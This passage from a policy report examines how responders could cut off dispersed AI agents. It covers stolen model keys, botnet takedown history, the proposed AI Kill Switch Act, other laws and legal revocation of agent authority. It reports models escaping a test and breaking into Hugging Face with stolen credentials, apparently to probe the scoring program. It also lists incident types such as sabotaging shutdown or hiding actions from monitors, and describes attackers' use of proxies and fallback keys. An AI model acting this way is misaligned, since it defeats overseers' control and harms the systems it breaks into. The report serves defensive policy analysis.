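| Find stolen keys within 3 days on average | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | About 7 fewer keys |
| Protect half the exposed applications | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | No change |
| Do both of the last two | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | About 12 fewer keys |

With no extra effort, the agents find 10 keys a day (50 × 0.2) and lose 5 (50 ÷ 10). If responders revoke one more, the pool makes up the loss in about five hours. If malware relies on a single built-in key, revoking that key could stop every copy.

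The formula assumes that the search grows in proportion to the pool, which is true only while the agents are short of inference. Once they have plenty, the number of badly protected applications limits what they can find, and responders might have to revoke nearly every key before the search slowed at all.

### Defences against replacement keys

Protecting applications before thieves reach them lowers r, but an owner who puts an application online and waits until the next day to secure it is probably too late. In December 2026, Amazon reported that half of its new decoys imitating AI systems received their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years earlier. Its decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*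 (2026).

The weaknesses were mostly old ones, such as default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and software with known flaws. Gateways deserve the most attention, as the OpenCode leak showed. Amazon advises customers to keep long-lived keys out of application settings. Owners can also restrict each key to known internet addresses, so that a thief who copies it cannot use it from elsewhere. This is less useful if the thief controls the gateway, since requests sent through it would come from a permitted address.

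Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, investigated an ARTEX-related theft in which the stolen token had no address restriction or rate limit. In one hour, the attackers used it to make about 400 requests to copy databases, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded. The token gave access to a Cloudflare account, not a model, but many model keys can be restricted in the same two ways.

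Spending limits reduce how much inference each stolen key can supply. Suppose the agents in the example need $500 of inference a day. If each of their 50 keys supplied $28,600 a day, as METR's did, any one key would cover that 57 times over, so responders would have to revoke all 50 to stop the work. If spending limits capped each key at $10 a day, the 50 keys would supply exactly $500, and every ten revocations would remove a fifth of the agents' inference.

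OpenAI and Anthropic let customers set limits on their keys, but a limit has to leave room for the customer's own work. A company that normally spends $1,000 a day and sets a daily limit of $2,000 could lose up to $21,000 over three weeks. That is far less than METR's $600,000 but still enough for many attacks on a cheap model. At the prices Check Point estimated, the certificate thieves would need 5 to 11 keys if each had a $10 limit, and the example's pool could easily supply them. Limits are therefore most useful against thieves who want expensive models or run large numbers of agents.

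Faster detection shortens L. The thief who stole METR's key had it for three weeks, so even Google's slowest deletion, which took 23 minutes, would have added less than 0.1% to the total. METR has since introduced spending alerts where providers allow them and monitoring for unusual key use. It has also worked to reduce the false alarms that had led its staff to ignore warnings. Some providers now automatically log users out and remove the stored payment card when they detect theft.

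Providers can spot stolen keys more easily than any one customer can, because they see thieves testing many customers' keys. One test request on one key looks harmless, but the same short test on fifty unrelated accounts within an hour looks suspicious. Cohen and Fogel recommend that companies running their own model servers set up alerts for similar patterns, such as one internet address trying several kinds of AI service. The ARTEX operators told their agents to send all traffic through proxies, which partly hides these patterns. Decoys avoid this problem, because an agent that mistakes a decoy for a working model service sends its records to the defender, whatever address it comes from.

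Whoever finds one stolen key should look for others taken with it. If a thief copies keys for five providers from one gateway and one provider disables its own key, the thief still has four. That provider could tell the gateway's owner, who can replace all five, or warn the other four providers directly. Telling the owner first is usually better, because only the owner knows which keys the gateway held and can fix the weakness that let the thief in. If the provider cannot reach the owner quickly, warning the other providers would do more good.

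Information about ARTEX reached its possible victims slowly. The FBI's alert of 13 November came 37 days after CrowdStrike's report and, according to Cybernews, summarised 11 earlier reports without describing any new incidents. Amazon published its findings on the same day. The FBI asked organisations to send login records, signs of misuse of AI services and other evidence, which could help investigators connect thefts from different providers. A weekly list of victims would be of limited use to a provider with keys in the key pool, because the stolen keys are used for new thefts every day.

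Cooperation among providers would also miss operators who don't need stolen keys. Censys found software for running a model gateway or reselling access on 43 of the 1,465 machines it counted, under 3%. Other operators could pay for a cheap model with an ordinary account. The certificate thieves could have kept working for $50 to $107 a day even if every stolen key had stopped working.

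## How long earlier takedowns lasted

Nobody counted ARTEX installations before the developer withdrew the code, so those campaigns can't show how long a cutoff lasts. Researchers have measured this for botnets, which are networks of hijacked, remotely controlled computers. Like a dispersed agent deployment, a botnet can survive the loss of any one machine but relies on shared infrastructure.

A bot is a hijacked computer whose owner usually doesn't know about the malware on it. In the most common design, the malware contacts a command server for instructions, such as to send spam or attack a website. It finds the server through a domain name, so the operator can move to a new hosting company and point the same name at the new server. Defenders can cut the connection by shutting down the server or by redirecting the domain name to a machine of their own, known as a sinkhole. A peer-to-peer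 botnet has no central server. According to the US Department of Justice, its bots pass commands directly to one another. Some malware also has a backup, such as a formula that generates new domain names every day, any of which the operator can register to regain control.

### McColo and the spam botnets

On 11 November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation into its customers. The command servers of six major botnets went offline with it. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examines seven weeks of email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate mail held steady at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam dropped as soon as McColo went offline. One of the provider's filters rejected mail to addresses that didn't exist.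 It had caught up to 900,000 messages on some days before the disconnection, and caught about 50,000 a day afterward.

Estimates of the worldwide drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam senders, saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam. Spamhaus suggests that the lowest estimates came from companies that counted only the spam left after such lists had blocked the rest. Clayton's data support this, because mail blocked by sender lists fell by more than spam as a whole.

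The evidence on recovery is less precise because Clayton's data stop 13 days after the disconnection. In December, Kelly (2008) reported in *McColo and SPAM*, from an Irish hosting company, that spam was gradually coming back but had not reached its old level. According to eWeek's *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*, the security company Symantec later saw the same volumes as before. Clayton also cites a Google report from March 2009 as evidence that the drop was temporary. Spam therefore probably took one to five months to recover.

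Disconnecting McColo left the malware on the victims' computers. When McColo regained a connection, bots controlled from its servers sent spam again in the few hours before the network company Telia cancelled the route. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) attributes the longer recovery to botnets moving to other hosting companies, where bots that looked up their server by name could find it.

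### Emotet

Emotet infected computers through email attachments, and its operators sold access to those computers to other criminals. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its several hundred servers and redirected the infected computers to machines run by police, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). On 25 April, officials used this control to remove the malware from the computers, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*.

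Emotet returned more than nine months after its takedown. Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, saw only leftover emails in the weeks after the takedown and nothing new until 15 November. Black Lotus Labs measured the revival in *Emotet Redux* (2022) using traffic on the network of its parent company, Lumen.

| | 2019 | November 2021 to early March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Command servers | More than 300 in one month | About 200 in nearly four months |
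| Average time a server stayed active | 38 days | 29 days |
| Infected computers | About 40,000 a day | About 130,000 in total, with fewer a day than in 2019 |

Emotet's command servers came back first, but the number of infected computers did not rise much until mid-January 2022, nearly a year after the takedown. In March, Emotet was still smaller than it had been in 2019. These are one company's figures, and they don't compare Emotet with its size in the weeks before the takedown.

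Emotet's operators rebuilt the botnet with help from criminals whose infrastructure the police had not taken. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at Check Point noticed that computers infected by another botnet, Trickbot, had begun to install Emotet. Trickbot had survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who think the operators of the Conti ransomware, who had been among Emotet's customers, did much to bring Emotet back.

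### DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. DDoS-for-hire sites let unskilled customers launch these attacks, with subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of these sites, about half of the sites then operating.

For *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues checked the sites every week before the seizures. They also hosted the police notice that replaced the seized sites, which let them count visitors. They measured attacks using four sources covering two years, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of the seizures from trends and seasonal changes. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation, so they had no obvious reason to understate its effect.

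| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Drop after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot, another network of decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, for the type of attack these sites mostly sell | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| The sites' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

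The last column converts the model's coefficients into percentages. Vu and colleagues put the overall drop at 20% to 40%, but the uncertainty is large, and the Hopscotch data are consistent with a drop of anywhere from 3% to 62%. Two of the four sources also recorded a significant drop the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures, so the researchers treat their estimate as an upper limit. In all four sources, attacks recovered within about six weeks.

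The effect on individual sites lasted longer. Of the 48 sites, 23 did not return. The other 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, but their new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Attacks recovered anyway because new sites opened and two major sites, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that sites reported, survived the seizures.

In May 2023, police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 sites, nine of which they had targeted before. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours, and none of the four sources showed a significant drop in attacks. After registering a new domain, operators took a median of 2 hours to get a site running, down from 8 hours the first time.

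Some of the seized sites also sold attacks wholesale to smaller sites, whose software placed the orders automatically. This automated traffic fell from about 1,400 sessions a day to fewer than 300 within a week. Months later, one customer's software, probably a reseller's, was still sending hundreds of requests a day to a defunct site.

An earlier operation, the FBI's seizure of 15 sites in December 2018, had much the same result. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a large internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic. One site soon reopened under a new domain.

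Police have since targeted customers as well. In April 2026, 21 countries took down 53 domains and sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). NightmareStresser survived the 2022 seizures and operated until September 2026, when the US government seized it again, as Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*. By then it reportedly had more than 550,000 users.

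### What makes a takedown last

An operator who keeps one working channel to the bots can use it to restore the others. Nadji and colleagues built a system to find the channels that responders miss. It took a botnet's known domain names and looked up other names that had recently pointed to the same machines. It also ran samples of the malware while blocking their connections, to see what they would try next.

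After the 2011 takedown of Kelihos, a botnet that sent about four billion spam messages a day, lookups of the targeted domains stopped completely. But the malware had a peer-to-peer backup, and new versions soon appeared. According to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*, Kelihos came back in a more robust form after each of several takedowns, until police arrested its operator.

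Most botnets were less well prepared. Of 45 that were active in April 2013, Nadji and colleagues found that 25 had no backup and 17 had only a fixed list of extra domains. They predicted that responders could probably cut the operators' connection to all 42 by seizing domains alone, but they did not test whether the operators would build new botnets afterwards. The figures are 13 years old, and criminals have had time to learn from later takedowns.

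Responders can defeat stronger backup channels if they fully understand how they work. The Conficker malware generated 50,000 possible domain names a day, so a group of companies and internet authorities worked out the formula and registered the names before the operator could. The operator never regained control, although Vu and colleagues note that millions of computers were still infected years later. A cutoff can therefore last even if nobody cleans the infected machines, as long as someone maintains the block.

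The August 2026 operation against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet active since 2003, cut off two channels at once. Each bot kept a list of other infected machines and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026) reports that responders used this check to replace the genuine entries with their own sinkholes. Most bots sat behind firewalls, so the responders had to wait for them to make contact. Investigators in four countries also seized the domains that stored Sality's malicious files, so bots holding old instructions could not download new malware. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) puts the botnet at more than 15,000 infected machines. It is too early to tell whether the operator will rebuild.

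Arrests matter most when an operation depends on a few people. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), in its review of earlier research, warns that operators who escape prosecution may revive a botnet and make it harder to take down next time. Vu and colleagues argue that in the DDoS-for-hire market, by contrast, arresting one seller generally helps competitors. Arrests may still have encouraged some sellers to leave. The day after the 2022 seizures, one wrote that the income was "risky and unsustainable".

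For a takedown to last, the companies that control the infrastructure also have to refuse to restore the operators' access. After responders seized the domains of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers, its operators bribed a domain registrar to return the domains.

### How AI agents differ from bots

Nobody appears to have measured attacks before and after a cutoff aimed at agents run by many separate operators. The claims below about how agents work rest on direct evidence, but the conclusions about how long a cutoff would last are inferred by analogy.

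An agent that uses a hosted model needs it for every decision, while a bot can carry out an order and then wait days for the next. A cutoff should therefore stop an agent's work sooner than a bot's, except for programs the agent has already started. However, the McColo bots resumed work as soon as their servers reappeared, and an agent whose harness has saved a log could probably do the same when its operator supplies a new key.

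Agent operators can also replace what they lose more easily than botnet operators can. After police removed Emotet from its victims' computers, its operators had to infect computers again, one by one. An agent's operator still has the harness and may only need to enter another provider's address and key. This is closer to a DDoS-for-hire site registering a new domain, which took hours. It may be even easier, because the site had to win back customers who couldn't find it, and many agents have no customers. The likely exceptions are operators who have no tested fallback or whose long tasks fail on a weaker model. Their loss could last much longer than six weeks.

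Police could remove Emotet from hijacked computers without much objection because the owners were victims who would normally be glad to lose it. Most agents run on machines that their operators own or rent, and the operators want the agents to keep running. Responders therefore can't count on a similar mass uninstall unless the agents run on hijacked machines.

A botnet's command servers usually serve only the botnet, and McColo hosted so much criminal activity that its suppliers could disconnect the whole company. But a large model provider serves mostly legitimate customers, so responders have to identify which accounts to suspend. The closest botnet case is the takedown of 3322.org, a domain under which customers could create their own names. In September 2012, a US court let Microsoft take over the domain's name system, redirect the names it judged malicious and keep the rest working.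 Nadji and colleagues found that names with links to known malware, on machines associated with the operation, still received about 14 times as many lookups as the names Microsoft had redirected. By analogy, a provider that suspends only the accounts it has identified will probably miss many others.

The number of operators may matter more than any of these technical differences. An arrest could end Kelihos because one person ran it. Agents run by hundreds of unrelated operators are more like the DDoS-for-hire market, where customers moved to the remaining sellers. If the analogy holds, one provider cutting off model access would reduce harmful activity for weeks at most, unless other providers acted too.

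A lull of a few weeks can still be enough. Police usually time their action against DDoS-for-hire sites for Christmas, when more people play online games and attacks increase, so the lull comes when it helps most. A cutoff of agents that lasted only a few days would cover the entire 48-hour campaign in the earlier example, even if every operator had found a replacement by the following week.

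## Who may order a cutoff, and what it costs others

Police and courts carried out the botnet takedowns with powers they already had over servers and domain names. No American law written for AI gives officials a similar power over a running model. That gap drew attention on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model still in testing used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The agents running on these models exchanged more than 70,000 messages and, according to investigators whom Perez quotes, seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face stopped them without an order from any official.

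Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order such a stop.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only to companies that run an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices, and offer it to others, for example through an API. The company and its affiliates would also need to have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. An expert interviewed by TechTarget expects few companies to reach that revenue. CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, would revise the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year.

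A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or Homeland Security identified as a risk
- shut the system down

CISA would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing inference, reducing the system's computing power, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Providers already have most of these options. The reference to use patterns matters most for dispersed agents, because a company could block every request that resembled those in a campaign without first identifying each account's owner.

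Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but only if it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
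- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security could then check compliance by audit or inspection.

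Companies can be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company earning $10 billion a year would take in $27 million a day and could pay the fine out of revenue, but Homeland Security could also ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

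The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair that month, wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers audits, transparency and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas. Lieu opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling.

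### Which agents an order would reach

| How the agents get a model | Could an order reach them? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary account with a covered company | Yes, once Homeland Security finds a covered incident |
| A stolen key for a covered company's model | Yes, but the key's owner would lose service too |
| An open-weight model run by a hosting company | Only if the model passes the cost test and the host earns $500 million a year from it |
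| An open-weight model on the operator's own machines | No, because the operator doesn't offer it to anyone else |
| A foreign provider | Possibly on paper, but US officials would struggle to enforce the order |

The definition of a covered company doesn't mention nationality, so a large foreign provider could meet it. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, an order to providers A and B would leave 10% of the original capability if both complied. If B were abroad and ignored the order, 34% would remain.

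Perez notes that the order would go to the company operating the AI system, not to compute providers or gateways. A cloud company that resold a covered model might count as an operator, since the bill includes companies that run "a system that incorporates such technology". Even then, the listed measures concern access to the model and would not clearly let Homeland Security shut down a rented server running somebody's harness.

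It is unclear whether the bill covers criminal campaigns. Harmful conduct triggers an order only if it was "unintended by a developer or operator" of the system. The ARTEX attackers intended what their agents did, so if they were operators, Homeland Security might be unable to issue an order. But another clause refers to "each operator or user," and the bill defines neither word, so a court might decide that the attackers were users and the model company was the operator. In that case, an order would be possible if the damage were large enough, because the company hadn't intended the attacks.

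Dispersal makes the damage threshold harder to apply. If 2,000 unrelated operators each cause $60,000 of damage with the same model, the total is $120 million, but no single operator comes near the $100 million threshold. The bill doesn't specify whether Homeland Security may add the losses together.

Another weakness is that a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, while some ARTEX break-ins took under three hours. Homeland Security could act sooner if a victim or its own analysts alerted it.

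The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, and that the bill covers systems offered to others, whereas this model was unreleased. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and that the agents had left theirs. The bill's broader phrase "other structured testing" would make that argument harder to win.

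### Objections and replies

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raises several objections, including that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. The three-hour ARTEX break-ins support this, at least for the first victims. An order would be more useful against a campaign that lasted for weeks, as several did.

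Thierer also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient instead of competing on safety. That could happen, but a legal minimum would still add something, because Ansari reviewed the published procedures of four large providers and found none that covered an emergency shutdown of a whole platform. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, similarly says in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down.

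The objection about foreign competitors is stronger. Thierer notes that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. The ARTEX operators mostly used Chinese models, so an order against American providers would have interrupted few of them and might have pushed others towards models outside its reach. The bill's supporters have a better case when a company loses control of its own strongest model, because the bill would apply directly to that company if the model was already on sale.

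Thierer's last concern is abuse. A government that can switch off an information system can also restrict speech, and Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly for that reason. The bill has some safeguards, including a requirement that orders be proportionate, a report to Congress and review by a federal appeals court. Even without the bill, the government took Fable 5 off the market in June through export controls, and it did not disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic contested that order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

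Reason also calls the bill a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", but the text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz compared a universal off-switch to shutting down the internet. The bill is much narrower, since each company would keep control of its own system. Rebholz's argument still shows the bill's main limit, which is that an order to one company would leave agents running on every other company's models.

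### What other laws allow

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Three of the seven provide for stopping a system already running: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

In the EU, a company using a high-risk AI system must suspend it if there is reason to think it is dangerous. The law also requires these systems to have a stop button, but no public authority can press it. The nearest European equivalent to an order under the American bill is the European Commission's power to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

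The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. It is more useful than the American bill in one respect, because officials can act before the harm occurs. But Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated organisation supports it. Vietnam's law lets the responsible agencies suspend a system after a serious incident.

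Courts can also act, usually after the damage is done. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other alleged attacks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about its safety.

To check whether authority was what was missing, Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and settled some of the disagreements by hand. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents left after screening, nothing stopped the system. In 632 incidents the system could have been stopped but wasn't, and in 506 of those legal authority was missing. But for agents and physical machines, the technical means of stopping them was usually missing. If that is right, the bill's duty to build shutdown controls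 may matter more for agents than its power to issue orders. The evidence is limited because agents account for only about a tenth of the incidents, and because the database records things that went wrong and so probably misses many successful stops.

Perez also found that no law in force covers compute providers' hardware, the servers that agents run on, or their power supply. The proposed remedy is an emergency power to give orders to compute providers, gateways and model-hosting services when serious harm is imminent. Each order would name the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short period unless renewed, and state the conditions for restoring service. This power could reach rented machines running open-weight models, which the American bill mostly does not cover. It would not reach a model on the operator's own computer, except perhaps through the gateway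 that connects the agent to its tools.

### When one provider acts alone

Each provider sees only its own customers' requests. In the earlier example, provider A could see the 850 deployments that used it, but not which of them had B as a fallback. B would see nothing until A cut off access, and then 250 deployments would switch to B within minutes.

B's chance of recognising the agents depends on how A made the cut. If A suspends only the suspicious accounts and tells B when it did so, accounts at B that became busy at that moment are a good lead. If A withdraws its model from everyone, legitimate customers switch too. If 99,750 of them arrived alongside the 250, only one newcomer in 400 would be a target, and the timing would help B very little.

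A may also hesitate to act first because it loses revenue from the accounts it suspends, while B gains customers and may not know that A suspended them. To warn B, A would have to share customer information with a competitor, which raises privacy and possibly antitrust questions, as Egan and Heim found when they considered similar sharing among compute providers. If A waits to act together with B, the agents have more time to do damage.

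An order to every covered company at once would solve part of this problem, but Homeland Security would need a separate finding against each one. The bill ties an order to an incident involving that company's own system. It does not require companies to warn one another. Perez found no law anywhere that requires the firms behind a shared deployment to cooperate in stopping it. The closest EU rule requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical assistance, but only so that the provider can comply with the EU's AI Act.

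The group that contained the Conficker malware had to rely on volunteers. One participant recalled that it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". The effort worked because the companies that controlled the domain names agreed on what to block. In a similar group, model providers would be asking one another to turn away paying customers, many of whom might be innocent.

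### The NIST guide and the reporting of incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test powerful agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the publication's title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

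The guide advises organisations to expect agents to find any gap in their controls. It recommends giving agents only the access a task needs, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway and watching especially for ways to copy a model's weights or run inference unobserved. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should also decide beforehand what will trigger a shutdown, including the failure of a monitoring system. Before restarting agents, they should check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work.

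This is sensible advice for a laboratory, but most of it assumes that one operator controls the whole environment. A provider dealing with hundreds of unrelated operators could use the parts on monitoring and restarting, but it couldn't build the sandbox that a customer's agents run in.

The guide asks organisations to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The National Law Review describes near-misses as events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. If the agencies passed this information on, other providers could learn which gap to close from an agent's failed escape at one company.

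Mandatory reports also go to governments. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. Neither state's law allows the agency that receives a report to stop the model, or provides for publishing individual reports. Under EU rules, providers must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. These deadlines suit an investigation better than a cutoff, and none of the rules requires a direct warning to the next provider the agents might use.

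Victims are sometimes the last to hear about an incident. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar objects that the October guide doesn't address organisations attacked by someone else's agents. The guide also omits login systems, OAuth grants and API tokens from its list of what to monitor, although agents act through these. OpenAI told Australia about an agent's breach 84 days after it happened. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened the second delay.

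At a NIST workshop in May 2026, which had more than 400 participants, attendees raised several problems closer to those of a dispersed deployment. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several connected services. Participants asked for better ways to revoke credentials, clearer duties for vendors and coordinated information sharing. Providers have no common procedure yet, but NIST plans further guidance on agents and supply chains that may eventually lead to one.

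### Hospitals, businesses and mistaken cutoffs

Any order that withdraws a whole model also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Under the bill, CISA must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and whether to require a switch to a backup or earlier version. With such a switch, a hospital whose software sorts patients by urgency could keep a weaker service instead of losing it. The switch might still go badly if nobody had tested it, and users would learn of the order only after the government had issued it.

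Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where a sudden stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. US workplace law therefore provides for an orderly shutdown even when a court halts a dangerous operation. Stopping an agent after it has taken money from one account but before it has credited another causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as treating urgent patients or authorising payments. Existing continuity rules require plans for emergencies, but none requires these organisations to be able to work without AI.

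Defenders need particular protection when a company withdraws a model from everyone, because attackers may recover first. Attackers can switch to any model that works, while a hospital or bank may need approval to use a new supplier. The company can avoid this problem by suspending only the attackers' accounts, if it identifies them correctly.

Even an accurate detector can flag many innocent accounts. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to a hostile campaign. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 900 hostile accounts and 999 innocent ones (999,000 × 0.001). If the provider suspended them all, more than half of the suspended customers would have done nothing wrong.

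Evidence from a second provider could help a great deal. If every customer used both providers, and each provider's detector were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, suspending only the accounts that both flagged would catch 810 hostile accounts and about one innocent one. In practice the mistakes would overlap more, because a security company testing its clients' networks with ARTEX, for example, would look suspicious to both. A criminal might also have an account with only one provider. The gain is still large enough to make shared reports worthwhile, even if the detectors make many of the same mistakes.

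A company that received an order under the bill would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. Homeland Security would then have five days to answer, so a company that used the full 48 hours might wait a week. No answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Only the company that received the order could ask for reconsideration, so hospitals and businesses that lost service would depend on it to argue their case.

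The bill also doesn't specify when an order ends or what the company must prove to restore service. The government released Fable 5 in stages after checking Anthropic's fix, and that process could serve as a template. Meanwhile, companies have begun adding terms like a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors, according to TechTarget. Contracts could also cover notice, fallback service and the order in which customers regain access.

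Whoever receives an order must also check that it is genuine. In an experiment that Perez describes, a stranger changed a display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. A forged order to a provider could interrupt service for far more people, so the provider needs to confirm who sent the order and whether that person has the authority to demand that step. The agent should have no part in either check.

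### Ending an agent's authority in law

A company that blocks an agent's credentials may still have to pay for what the agent does before others learn of the block. Suppose a factory withdraws its ordering agent's authority at noon. The agent orders a pump part at 12:02, and the supplier's system receives notice of the withdrawal at 12:04. The agent no longer had the factory's permission to order, but the factory had led the supplier to believe it did, and the supplier had no reason to think otherwise. Under common law, the factory is probably bound by the order.

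In law, an agent's actual authority is the permission it really has, and its ostensible authority is the permission it appears to have. Blycha and colleagues cite an English case of 1879 in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but a trader who didn't know this could still hold him to the agent's dealings. A human agent deals with few enough people for a business to notify them all, but an AI agent may deal with thousands, and each can hold the business to the agent's dealings until they learn that its authority has ended.

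Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture called Autonomy Under Law (AULA) to shorten that period. Each agent would have an entry in a public registry that ties it to a legally responsible person or company. Software at both ends of a transaction would check the agent's authority before each act. Revocation would work as follows:

1. An event that the parties have agreed on triggers it, such as a breach of contract, an instruction from the owner or an unauthorised copy of the agent.
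2. A control system cancels the agent's authority and every credential derived from it, including those of the agents it has delegated work to.
3. The system notifies the software that checks the agent's acts, at the owner's end and at each counterparty's.
4. A counterparty that has received the notice refuses the agent. One that has not can continue to rely on the old credential until it expires.
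5. The system records when the authority ended in law and when the agent actually stopped.

The factory's contract with its supplier would specify who bears the cost of orders placed during the four-minute gap. The parties could also agree to narrow an agent's authority instead of ending it, for example by letting it track deliveries but not place new orders. This could spare a hospital or utility much of the harm from a complete stop. The limits need careful drafting, since the software can enforce only those that are written down.

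The proposal handles copies of an agent more simply than most technical schemes do. An unregistered copy has no valid credential, so any organisation that admits only registered agents would turn it away. A copy with a stolen credential works until the revocation arrives or the credential expires. But an unregistered agent could still deal with everyone outside the scheme. The people running ARTEX did not want their agents traced to them, and the owners of the systems they broke into had never agreed to deal with them.

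Blycha and colleagues list practical testing as an open question. Legislators would also have to decide whether an entry in the registry counts as notice to businesses that have no contract with the agent's owner. Without a law establishing this, a supplier that never checked the registry could still argue that it dealt with the agent in good faith.
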